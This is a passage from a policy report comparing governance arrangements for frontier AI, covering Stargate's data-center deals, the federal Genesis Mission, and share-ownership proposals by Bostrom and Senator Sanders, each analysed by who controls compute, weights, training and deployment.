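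MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far from what governments would consider today, but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders expected superintelligence soon. That expectation seems likely to make allies more willing to consider them, but it would also make Washington more reluctant to share control, so it is unclear whether a deal would become more likely. MacAskill thinks sharing the cost would be a more important consideration if leaders expected AI to matter only as much as electricity did.

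### Replies to the proposal

The proposal has drawn little published criticism so far. One newsletter reader suggested that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, could host the project. All nine founders belong to the OECD, but it normally decides by consensus, so the US would probably insist on different voting rules.

A more serious objection comes from a commenter discussing *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argues that stopping the technology from spreading out of a multinational project would be hard, perhaps impossible, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. The report also lists the spread of dangerous technology as an unsolved problem.

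The Manhattan Project partly supports this worry, since Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with a British team. But American citizens also spied for the Soviets there, so excluding allies would not have kept the secret. In an AGI project, splitting the encrypted weights would not stop researchers from passing on training methods.

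## Stargate, a privately owned venture announced at the White House

Like Comsat, Stargate is a private venture, but no act of Congress established it and it has no known public directors. President Trump presented it at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. The companies announced that they would build data centers for OpenAI, although the setting suggested a national project.

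### What the companies promised

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, would provide the initial equity. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son would be chairman. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

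Most of the money still had to be raised. Data Phoenix's *Stargate, the data center project deserving of a White House event* cites a Financial Times finding that OpenAI and SoftBank, the two lead partners, each planned to contribute more than $15 billion and to get the rest from lenders and other investors. Their own money might therefore have covered little more than 6 percent of the total. The first $100 billion reportedly included projects already under way, such as a data center in Abilene, Texas (S&P Global, 2025).

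Son told the White House audience that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow, Fortune (2025) reported. But the plan was about land, power and chips. OpenAI and SoftBank didn't say who would approve a training run or release a model, presumably because OpenAI already made those decisions and they saw no reason to change that.

### What the government contributed

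OpenAI and SoftBank did not mention any government money, board seat, share of the compute or veto power. At the event, Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get enough electricity. He also gave them a lot of publicity. The companies had been planning the project since 2024, though their leaders credited Trump with making it happen.

The federal role grew in March 2026, when the Energy Department announced a "unique public-private partnership" at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, is building a data center campus there, partly on federal land. The terms that the Department of Energy (2026) describes are closer to those between a landlord and a tenant than to shared ownership or shared decisions. The department leases land to an SB Energy affiliate, and SB Energy pays for faster cleanup of the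 site and for $4.2 billion of transmission lines.

Federal agencies are also helping with permits. In June, the campus became the first computing project in a federal program called FAST-41, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), which calls the campus a "frontier training AI data center". Projects in the program still have to pass their environmental reviews, but they get a public timetable for them and an office that coordinates the agencies involved.

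Whether the project receives public money is less clear. In its filing, *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, the sponsor anticipates no federal financing for the data center complex. However, the Commerce Department awarded funding to the gas plant that will power the complex, using $33.3 billion that Japan is providing under a trade agreement. American officials helped decide where that money went.

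The gas plant's future owner is unclear. The Department of Energy writes that SB Energy will build it, whereas Switchgear Magazine (2026), relaying Cleveland.com, reports that the United States will build and own it. If the second account is right, the federal government would own the plant that powers a private data center, which would give it strong leverage in a dispute but no say over the models.

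Local government has offered support too. Pike County's draft terms from November 2026 would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). In return, SB Energy would pay local schools and other public bodies up to $1.5 billion if it completes all 17 buildings. The county was still seeking residents' comments before making a final agreement.

None of these documents gives the government a board seat or a veto, or reserves any compute for it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) comes closest. It describes a data center that "could have dedicated support" for research in fields such as fusion and national security, but that wording doesn't establish a contractual right. The lease may contain terms that the department hasn't summarized.

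The only published promise that would affect daily operations is that the project will use less power, or supply some to the local grid, during emergencies and major storms. This might interrupt a training run, but the interruption would not depend on what the model could do.

### From one company to a set of separate deals

By September 2025, Stargate had become a name for many projects. SoftBank (2025) described it that month as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and announced five more sites with its partners. The new sites brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. (A gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor.) The partners expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2025.

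The company they had announced in January seems never to have started operating. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relayed a report by The Information that the joint venture had hired nobody and was developing no data centers. The three partners had argued about who was responsible for what. OpenAI had then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders wouldn't finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. It missed its target of securing 10 gigawatts through them by the end of 2025, and bought compute from Amazon, Google and others.

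Abilene is the clearest example of how the Oracle deals work. According to The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*, the developer Crusoe owns the site, Oracle leases it and fills it with servers, and OpenAI uses the servers to train and run its models. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts.

Oracle responded to the resulting bad press by saying that two buildings at Abilene were fully operational and the rest were on schedule, as Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reports. The companies' July 2025 agreement to develop another 4.5 gigawatts also remained in place. In November 2026, Oracle said it had all the financing it needed for the current round of construction, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры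 OpenAI* (2026).

SoftBank now contributes mainly through SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the company in January 2026, and OpenAI chose it to build and operate a site in Milam County, Texas, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026).

The Ohio campus is much larger. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of capacity there, counting only the power for computing equipment. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will start paying for each part when it becomes available. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction should continue until 2032.

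Nvidia made the Ohio lease easier to finance. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, describes a guarantee covering the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease, nobody else wants the space, and SB Energy has to sell the site for less than it is supposed to be worth, Nvidia would reportedly pay the difference, up to $105 billion. Lenders therefore depend less on OpenAI being able to pay its rent in the 2040s.

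| Site | Who owns it | How OpenAI gets the compute | Capacity | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Through Oracle, which leases the site and runs the servers | 1.2 GW | Two of eight buildings running in March 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Lease from SB Energy | 1.2 GW | Not yet operating in September 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, partly on leased federal land | 20-year lease from SB Energy | About 8 GW | First 800 MW due in 2028 |
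| New Mexico | Unclear | Through Oracle, which owns the chips | Planned size in gigawatts unclear | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Near Detroit, Michigan | Related Digital | Through Oracle | Unclear | Announced by March 2026 |

At the last count, in March 2026, two of Abilene's eight buildings were open. If the buildings are about the same size, those two had about 0.3 gigawatts between them, or 3 percent of the planned 10 gigawatts. More has probably opened since. SB Energy had no working data center when it filed to go public in September, though *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing* (Basil, 2026) reports that it had a backlog of about $439 billion. By October, it was considering postponing the share sale until December or later, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

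The unfinished sites could still be important. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have the equivalent of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. If OpenAI could use the whole site equally well, a training run just large enough to need approval under MacAskill's draft treaty would take less than six days there.

### Owning the building, renting it and controlling the model

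Stargate changes the answer to only the first of the five control questions. Developers own the buildings, and Oracle owns the chips at some sites. OpenAI still starts and stops its own training runs, holds the weights and decides on deployment, and its board appoints its chief executive. Son may chair a company that was supposed to build data centers, but nothing published gives that company a vote on models. SoftBank has influence as a major investor in OpenAI, which it would have even without Stargate.

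The Abilene site could change hands several times without anyone but OpenAI acquiring a right to a model trained there. Suppose OpenAI trains a model at the site and Crusoe then sells it to a pension fund. The fund gets the buildings and Oracle's rent. If Oracle's lease later runs out, Oracle has to leave but can take its servers. OpenAI loses access to those servers if its contract with Oracle runs out, but it can take the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive that costs a few hundred dollars.

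In Hart's terms, each owner has the residual control right over its own asset. Crusoe can decide anything about the buildings that its lease leaves open, and OpenAI can decide anything about the weights that its contracts leave open. But these assets are less separate physically than they are legally. Oracle operates the Abilene site, so a dishonest technician there might be able to copy a model and gain real power over the weights without any right to them.

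### Who has leverage over OpenAI

The companies and agencies behind Stargate can still put pressure on OpenAI. Lenders have already done so by refusing to finance OpenAI's own data centers, which largely determined that it would rent its compute from others.

Chip suppliers have a different kind of leverage. When Oracle and OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped court Meta as a tenant so that the space would use its chips rather than those of its rival AMD. The Ohio campus will use only Nvidia's AI chips. OpenAI has some freedom to use other suppliers' chips, but not in buildings where its landlord depends on Nvidia's guarantee.

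SB Energy has less leverage over OpenAI than a landlord usually has over a tenant. In its filing, it calls itself "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as both tenant and investor, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*. It also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares on set terms. Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI* values them at $5.5 billion at the end of June 2026. Since SB Energy needed to give OpenAI a financial incentive to become a tenant, it would probably hesitate to evict it.

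The Energy Department may be the most powerful landlord because it can reverse its decisions for political reasons. Within four months in 2026, the Interior Department paid wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up federal leases, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. Seven states have sued over the payments. A later administration could try the same with a data center. The law on offshore leases has a formula for compensating a company that loses one, but the laws behind the Ohio lease do not. This seems a real risk to the Ohio campus, though part of it is on private land.

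If OpenAI were training a model in Ohio in 2029 that alarmed everyone else involved, the lenders could refuse to finance the next building. Nvidia could delay delivering more chips, though it would lose some sales. SB Energy could look for a breach of the lease, and the Energy Department could threaten to take back its land. Permitting agencies could delay further construction if they found a legal reason, but they would have little power over buildings that were already open. All of them could make compute scarcer or more expensive for OpenAI. But unless their contracts contain unpublished terms, none could order OpenAI to stop the run or forbid it to deploy the finished model from another site.

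Losing a data center can still disrupt a lab's work. When Amazon's cloud division stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, Parler went offline. It kept its software, found another host and returned about a month later. A lab would find it much harder to replace several gigawatts in a month, so a landlord who cut the power could in effect end a training run. This control is crude, since the landlord would also stop everything else running at the data center and would probably face a lawsuit. It also works best when the lab has no other supplier, and OpenAI gets its compute from many.

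The government could get finer control through contracts. It might lease land only to a developer whose tenant agreed to meet security standards, allow inspections or halt when a federal official ordered it to. OpenAI wants the land and the permits, so it would have some reason to accept. But these terms would cover only the sites where the government had something to offer, so OpenAI could do its most sensitive training elsewhere.

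### The argument over a federal backstop

A larger opportunity to set conditions appeared in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop" to help finance AI chips. She meant a guarantee that would let companies borrow more, at lower interest. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, banks might lend $6 billion, and investors would have to provide the other $4 billion. If the Treasury promised to repay the loan if the borrower defaulted, banks might lend $9 billion at a lower interest rate. Taxpayers would pay nothing at first but would bear most of the risk.

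The idea was unpopular. Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five companies building frontier models, so others would take over if one failed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pressed the White House to say whether it planned to rescue AI companies.

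Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. OpenAI had also recently asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Altman suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves and keep the profits. This was the only idea in the exchange that would have changed who owns the compute, and it would not have given a government any say over OpenAI's models.

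The argument was mostly about who should bear the losses. Critics wanted no guarantee, so they had little reason to say what the government should get in return for one. Supporters wanted cheaper capital. Neither side made government approval of training runs or releases a central demand. Later proposals for the government to own shares in OpenAI focus more on what the public would receive.

Past rescues show that federal credit can come with considerable control. When Congress guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, it set up a board to supervise them, required concessions from workers and lenders, and let the government take warrants in the company. In March 2009, the Obama administration made the chief executive of General Motors resign as a condition of further aid. Similar terms for a lab could answer the fifth control question, and perhaps the second and fourth. But Chrysler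 and General Motors accepted those terms because they were close to collapse, and a lab that could borrow elsewhere would negotiate harder.

Nvidia's promise in Ohio is a private version of the backstop that the US government declined to give. Under the published terms, Nvidia gets a customer for its chips and a stake in SB Energy, but no vote on what OpenAI trains. A government that gave the same backstop might ask for more in return, but it would also share Nvidia's interest in keeping OpenAI in business, which could make it less willing to use the powers it already has. An official deciding whether to take a dangerous model offline would know that the lost revenue might lead OpenAI to default, and that the Treasury might then owe up to $105 billion.

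## The Genesis Mission, a federal platform with labs as partners

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, whereas it is only a landlord in Stargate. President Trump created the mission with Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025, a year after the congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright made a similar comparison in the department's launch announcement. The mission is not the project the commission wanted, though these comparisons make the two easy to confuse.

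Trump's Genesis Mission order told federal agencies to use AI to speed up scientific research, starting with data and computers the government already had. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and it gives the government no claim to the labs' own models.

### What the order lets officials do

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the secretary of energy responsible for carrying out the mission within his department. He sets priorities and must bring the department's resources for the mission into one secure system, the American Science and Security Platform. He may pick a senior political appointee to run the mission day to day, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, now directs it. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership" of the mission. He coordinates the other agencies, issues guidance, and reviews the secretary's list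 of scientific problems for the mission to work on.

This leaves some doubt about who is in charge. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) described the mission as "led by the White House", although its director works at the Energy Department. Kratsios can tell Wright what the president wants, but Wright's department has the supercomputers and the people who understand them, so it probably has most of the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Neither man can commandeer another agency. The health department, for instance, only has to use the platform as far as its own legal duties and budget allow.

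The platform should eventually connect supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. A chemist could ask an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps by itself, to suggest molecules for separating rare-earth metals. The agent would simulate them on a supercomputer, have a robotic laboratory make the best ones, and use the results to choose the next batch. To support such work, the order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field such as biology.

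Trump gave the secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 problems, 90 days to list the available computers, and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. The secretary had until day 240 to review the government's robotic laboratories. By day 270, August 21, 2026, he had to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. The department promised research teams access to the platform by July, though that promise doesn't show how well the platform works. The secretary must also report to the president every year but doesn't have to publish the report.

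The order adds no money, doesn't invoke the Defense Production Act, and gives officials no new power over companies. A later president could also cancel it without Congress. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law that would give the mission a firmer legal basis.

### The terms for outside partners

For companies and universities, the order mostly lists rules that the secretary has to write. He must produce standard agreements for sharing data and models, and set policies on who owns, licenses and sells the mission's intellectual property, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Outsiders who want to use the platform must pass vetting and follow federal rules on classified information, privacy and exports.

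These rules apply to anyone who uses the government's data and machines. An OpenAI engineer needs approval to work on the platform, but not to train the company's next model in Texas.

By December 18, 2025, 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among them, along with chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD. Such memorandums usually record intentions and commit the parties to little. OpenAI's provides for sharing information and a way to negotiate specific agreements later, according to the company's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

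*US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech* lists contributions of computing platforms and simulation models from Nvidia, and cloud services and AI tools from Microsoft and Google. The department wants whatever the companies produce to be "architecture-agnostic", presumably so it can change suppliers without starting again.

The partners now work through a consortium that the research organization RTI International administers for the Department of Energy. In July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) valued their commitments at more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. By November, industry had committed $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

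The commission wanted the government to fund leading AI companies. In the Genesis Mission, much of the support goes the other way, with companies contributing computing and models to the government. Officials therefore have less leverage than they would as a large customer, because they have less funding to withhold and depend on the companies to keep contributing.

OpenAI's work at Los Alamos gives the government a little more control. The company has put some of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The government therefore seems to have working copies of OpenAI's weights on its own machine. If Venado has no connection to outside networks, OpenAI can't switch those copies off remotely. But OpenAI presumably still owns the models, and it decides whether Los Alamos gets newer ones. Without updates, the government's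 copies will lose much of their value within a year or so.

### Who owns the resulting models

Ownership varies by project. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* leaves the division of intellectual property to a separate agreement between the collaborators. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, research teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. DuPont, by contrast, gave up its patents and handed its plutonium over to the government.

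That arrangement is fairly easy to apply to a new alloy, but an AI model can be harder to divide. Suppose a university fine-tunes a company's model (trains it a little further) on federal data from fusion experiments. The company owns the original weights, the government supplied the data, and the university did the work. Mondaq's legal commentary *Genesis Mission* describes the licensing of fine-tuned models as one of the program's difficult questions. If the project agreement doesn't settle this question, the parties will have to argue about who has the residual control right.

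In a request for information about a related consortium, the Department of Energy asked which intellectual property rights it should give the government, the national laboratories and their partners, according to STM's *DOE asks for input on AI model development*.

In August, the Department of Energy (2026) announced an initiative to produce some scientific foundation models with open weights, which anyone can download. This avoids a dispute over who may use the models, though the department can't reverse the release.

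### Projects and money after one year

On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects from more than 5,000 applications. According to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The department could still cancel any of them while it negotiated the terms. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest project, worth $60 million over three years, aims to halve both the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one.

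The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, that the department added in October. By then the portfolio had reached 297 projects. One will simulate a fusion device, and another will design microchips that can survive in space. These are mostly plans for research, so it is too early to judge the mission by its scientific results.

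More than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, but that figure includes datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so it may overstate the new money. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding". He has also disputed reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

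### Who controls what

The five control questions have different answers for the models that the mission produces and for the models that its partners train for themselves.

| Control question | Models built through the mission | The labs' own leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute? | The government owns the national laboratories' computers. Companies own the cloud services they contribute. | The labs or their landlords and cloud providers |
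| Who starts and stops training? | Probably each project team, though the department can withhold its computers | The lab |
| Who holds the weights? | It depends on the project agreement. Anyone can hold open weights. | The lab, with some copies on government machines |
| Who decides on deployment? | The department controls use on its platform. Owners probably decide on other uses. | Usually the lab |
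| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The president appoints the energy secretary with the Senate's consent and can fire him. The secretary may choose the director. | The lab's board |

The department's position in the middle column is strong because it owns the machines and much of the data. It doesn't employ most of the scientists, but it can replace the contractors who do. This doesn't give it a say in decisions about the models in the last column, which are much more likely to become AGI.

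### Is this the AGI Manhattan Project?

The mission resembles the Manhattan Project in some ways. It uses the national laboratories that grew out of the bomb program, and some of its work is for nuclear weapons. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the department's weapons agency plans to use AI to design and test weapon components faster, and will also focus on classified AI development.

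The mission may also include work toward AGI. Soon after the launch, the department announced $320 million for AI infrastructure, including a consortium for building "self-improving AI models", according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). If these models could take over AI research, the mission would be much closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. But the department has described them as tools for science and engineering, in areas such as microelectronics, so "self-improving" may only mean that they learn from new experiments.

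The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Gil complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI, which is "for science, for engineering". Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that he has named more specific targets, including reliable quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. A model could help with both without being able to do most human jobs.

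The mission is also unusually open for a supposed Manhattan Project. The department has a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan and wants to publish model weights. Gil described his approach to an audience in February as "everybody's invited", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). This openness suggests that the government probably doesn't expect the mission to produce a decisive weapon.

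The administration's newer vocabulary makes the Genesis Mission sound more like an AGI project but doesn't appear to have changed the work. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, calls Genesis the country's "flagship SI-for-Science initiative" (SI stands for super intelligence). The same site offers "SI literacy" to schoolchildren, so the term seems to mean roughly what "AI" meant a year earlier. In October's list of awards, a project with "AI-extended" in its title "will harness SI" to extract rare-earth metals.

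The budget is further evidence against the claim. At their 2025 rate of about $350 billion a year, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spend $5 billion on AI in a little over five days. The comparison is rough, because much of their spending serves paying customers and the mission also benefits from supercomputers the government had already bought, but the gap is too large for either point to matter much. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be roughly $120 billion a year today, about 250 times what the Senate draft would allow the Energy Department for Genesis.

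It would therefore be misleading to call Genesis an AGI project, though it could become the start of one.

### What would have to change

The president or Congress would first have to change the mission's goal from building better tools for particular sciences to building a general model. The department would then need far more compute and a team that could train such a model. It could build that team at a national laboratory, but the people with the most experience work for AI labs, and nothing in the order would make them move.

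The other route is to bring the labs' own models into the mission. This would require contracts giving the department rights it doesn't appear to have now, such as a veto over certain training runs, a permanent copy of the weights, or a say in deployment. Without those rights, the government could spend $120 billion and still have only the influence of a very large customer.

Genesis makes this route easier than it was in 2024. The Energy Department, which Harris and Harris expected to oversee a superintelligence project, is gaining some of the experience it lacked. It also has working relationships with the leading labs and is setting up procedures for vetting outsiders.

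OpenAI's memorandum allows for later agreements, so the department could ask for a say over training without waiting for a new law. But it would have to offer OpenAI something in return, and it already struggles to pay for the current mission.

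## Proposals that work through share ownership

The Energy Department would need new contracts to get a say over the labs' own models. The government could instead become a part-owner of the labs, by buying shares or collecting them as a tax. In Hart's theory, the owner of an asset makes every decision that contracts leave open. But a company can have thousands of owners, so what the government could decide would depend on how many shares it had and what rights came with them.

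### What shares give their owner

An ordinary share gives its owner part of any dividend and one vote. Shareholders mainly use their votes to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. They also vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but almost never on what the company sells. Ordinary shares therefore give their owners a direct say in who appoints and removes a lab's leaders, but influence over training and deployment only through those leaders.

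A board seat also gives access to internal reports that other shareholders don't see. Companies can also issue shares that carry no vote or many votes. A "golden share" lets its holder veto certain decisions. The federal government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. That September, the company reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after the administration threatened to use its veto.

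Suppose a lab has 1,000 ordinary shares and pays $10 billion a year in dividends. Its chief executive wants to release a model that the government considers dangerous. The table shows what the government would get from each of three stakes, assuming shareholders elect the whole board at once.

| Government's stake | Yearly income | Power over the board | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|
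| 50 ordinary shares (5%) | $500 million | Needs up to 451 more votes to win an election | None of its own |
| 500 ordinary shares (50%) | $5 billion | Wins if any other shareholder doesn't vote, and ties if they all vote against it | Only through the directors it elects |
| One golden share with a veto over releases | None | None | Can stop it |

A tie would help the chief executive, because sitting directors usually stay in office until shareholders elect someone else. The golden share would let the government stop the release immediately, but not choose a new chief executive or make the lab train a safer model.

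A lab's own rules can further weaken ordinary shares. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company in October 2025 but chose none of its directors, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints them. The government also accepted little control when it took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

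### Bostrom's case for open investment

In most of the American proposals, the public would own part of a lab through the government. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) instead favors having people and governments worldwide buy shares directly. Companies would develop AGI, and the home government would regulate them and promise not to seize them. Bostrom describes this as basically the status quo, though the labs would have to move closer to the ideal version of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step toward this model in June 2026, when both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

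Bostrom's most detailed example involves a single American company, "AGI Corp", but he takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. Each Class A share would have one vote, each Class B share 10, and each Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company might sell Class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and reserve Class C for founders and other key parties.

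If AGI Corp issued a million Class A shares and 2,000 Class C shares, the Class C owners would have two-thirds of the votes and about 0.2 percent of the profits. Bostrom says his figures are only illustrative, and that ideally both votes and profits should be spread widely. But his model would allow a few founders to keep control while everyone else invests.

The government could block a release, require staff vetting, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares.

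To make that promise more credible, AGI Corp could keep data centers and model weights in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centers would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. Unlike MacAskill, Bostrom explains how to stop one small country from shutting everything down, for example by making a shutdown require two-thirds of the countries to withhold their messages. But storing weights abroad would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

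Bostrom has several reasons for preferring this to nationalization:

- **Legal protection.** The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including shares that foreigners own. Congress can override a treaty with a later law. In 1946, it cut Britain off from atomic technology despite Roosevelt's written agreements with Churchill.
- **Incentives.** Powerful people who own shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure. Rival countries could profit from the company's success, so they might be less desperate to race it or sabotage it.
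- **Cost.** Private investors would provide most of the money.
- **Fairness.** A project that belonged only to Americans would exclude almost 96 percent of the world's people. On a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, Bostrom scores such a project at 0.96 and global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.
- **Two vetoes.** The company and the government could each stop a dangerous model. In a government-run project, only the government could.

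The fairness comparison seems to favor his model too much. It measures who owns shares, but founders with 1,000 votes a share would make power much less equally distributed than money. The veto argument is better, though it depends on the company and the government sometimes disagreeing, and a president and a chief executive planning a power grab together would not veto each other.

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He also concedes that China might keep its own AGI project even if it could invest in an American one, because the US government might refuse to sell it the best models. If AI advanced very quickly, he says, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and the government might need representatives inside the company. He accepts that this could become soft nationalization, in which the company stays privately owned but the government gains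 much of the control, and says that shareholders might then need extra safeguards. He also thinks an AGI company might be easier to seize than an arms maker because it would have enormous profits and relatively few employees to defend it. He holds the proposal tentatively and published it mainly so that people could compare it with the others.

One commenter, who says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objects that the model would legitimize a huge windfall for people who made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, perhaps by an extra 10 percentage points on gains above $1 trillion. He rules out rates close to 100 percent, which would amount to confiscation.

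### Senator Sanders's 50 percent stake

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed a much heavier tax. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. If it later gave 10 shares to employees, it would owe the fund 10 more.

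The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales. The bill covers data centers, AI chips and advanced robots as well as models, so the public would own half of many companies that supply the labs' compute. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses.

The shares would carry voting rights, and Sanders clearly wants control as well as income. The fund would get half of every class of stock, so founders couldn't protect themselves with shares that carry extra votes. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors through its own class of stock, and the fund would presumably get half of that class too. Columbia Gorge News quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that Sanders "wants political control". Sanders doesn't hide this aim, though he would probably call it democratic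 control.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and elect as many directors as it could. These directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to other shareholders. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four, including the chair, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. The president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 suggests a president might ignore such a rule.

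With half the shares, the commission in Sanders's proposal would usually win board elections because some shareholders don't vote, but a founder with a large block and loyal allies might force a tie. A chief executive the founder supports could then keep releasing models. A golden share would more reliably let the public stop a release, while a 51 percent stake would be safer if Sanders wants the public to run the companies.

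The income is also uncertain. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That would take about $350 billion a year. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mostly from dividends. Many AI companies have no profits to distribute. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

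### OpenAI's 5 percent and the administration's talks

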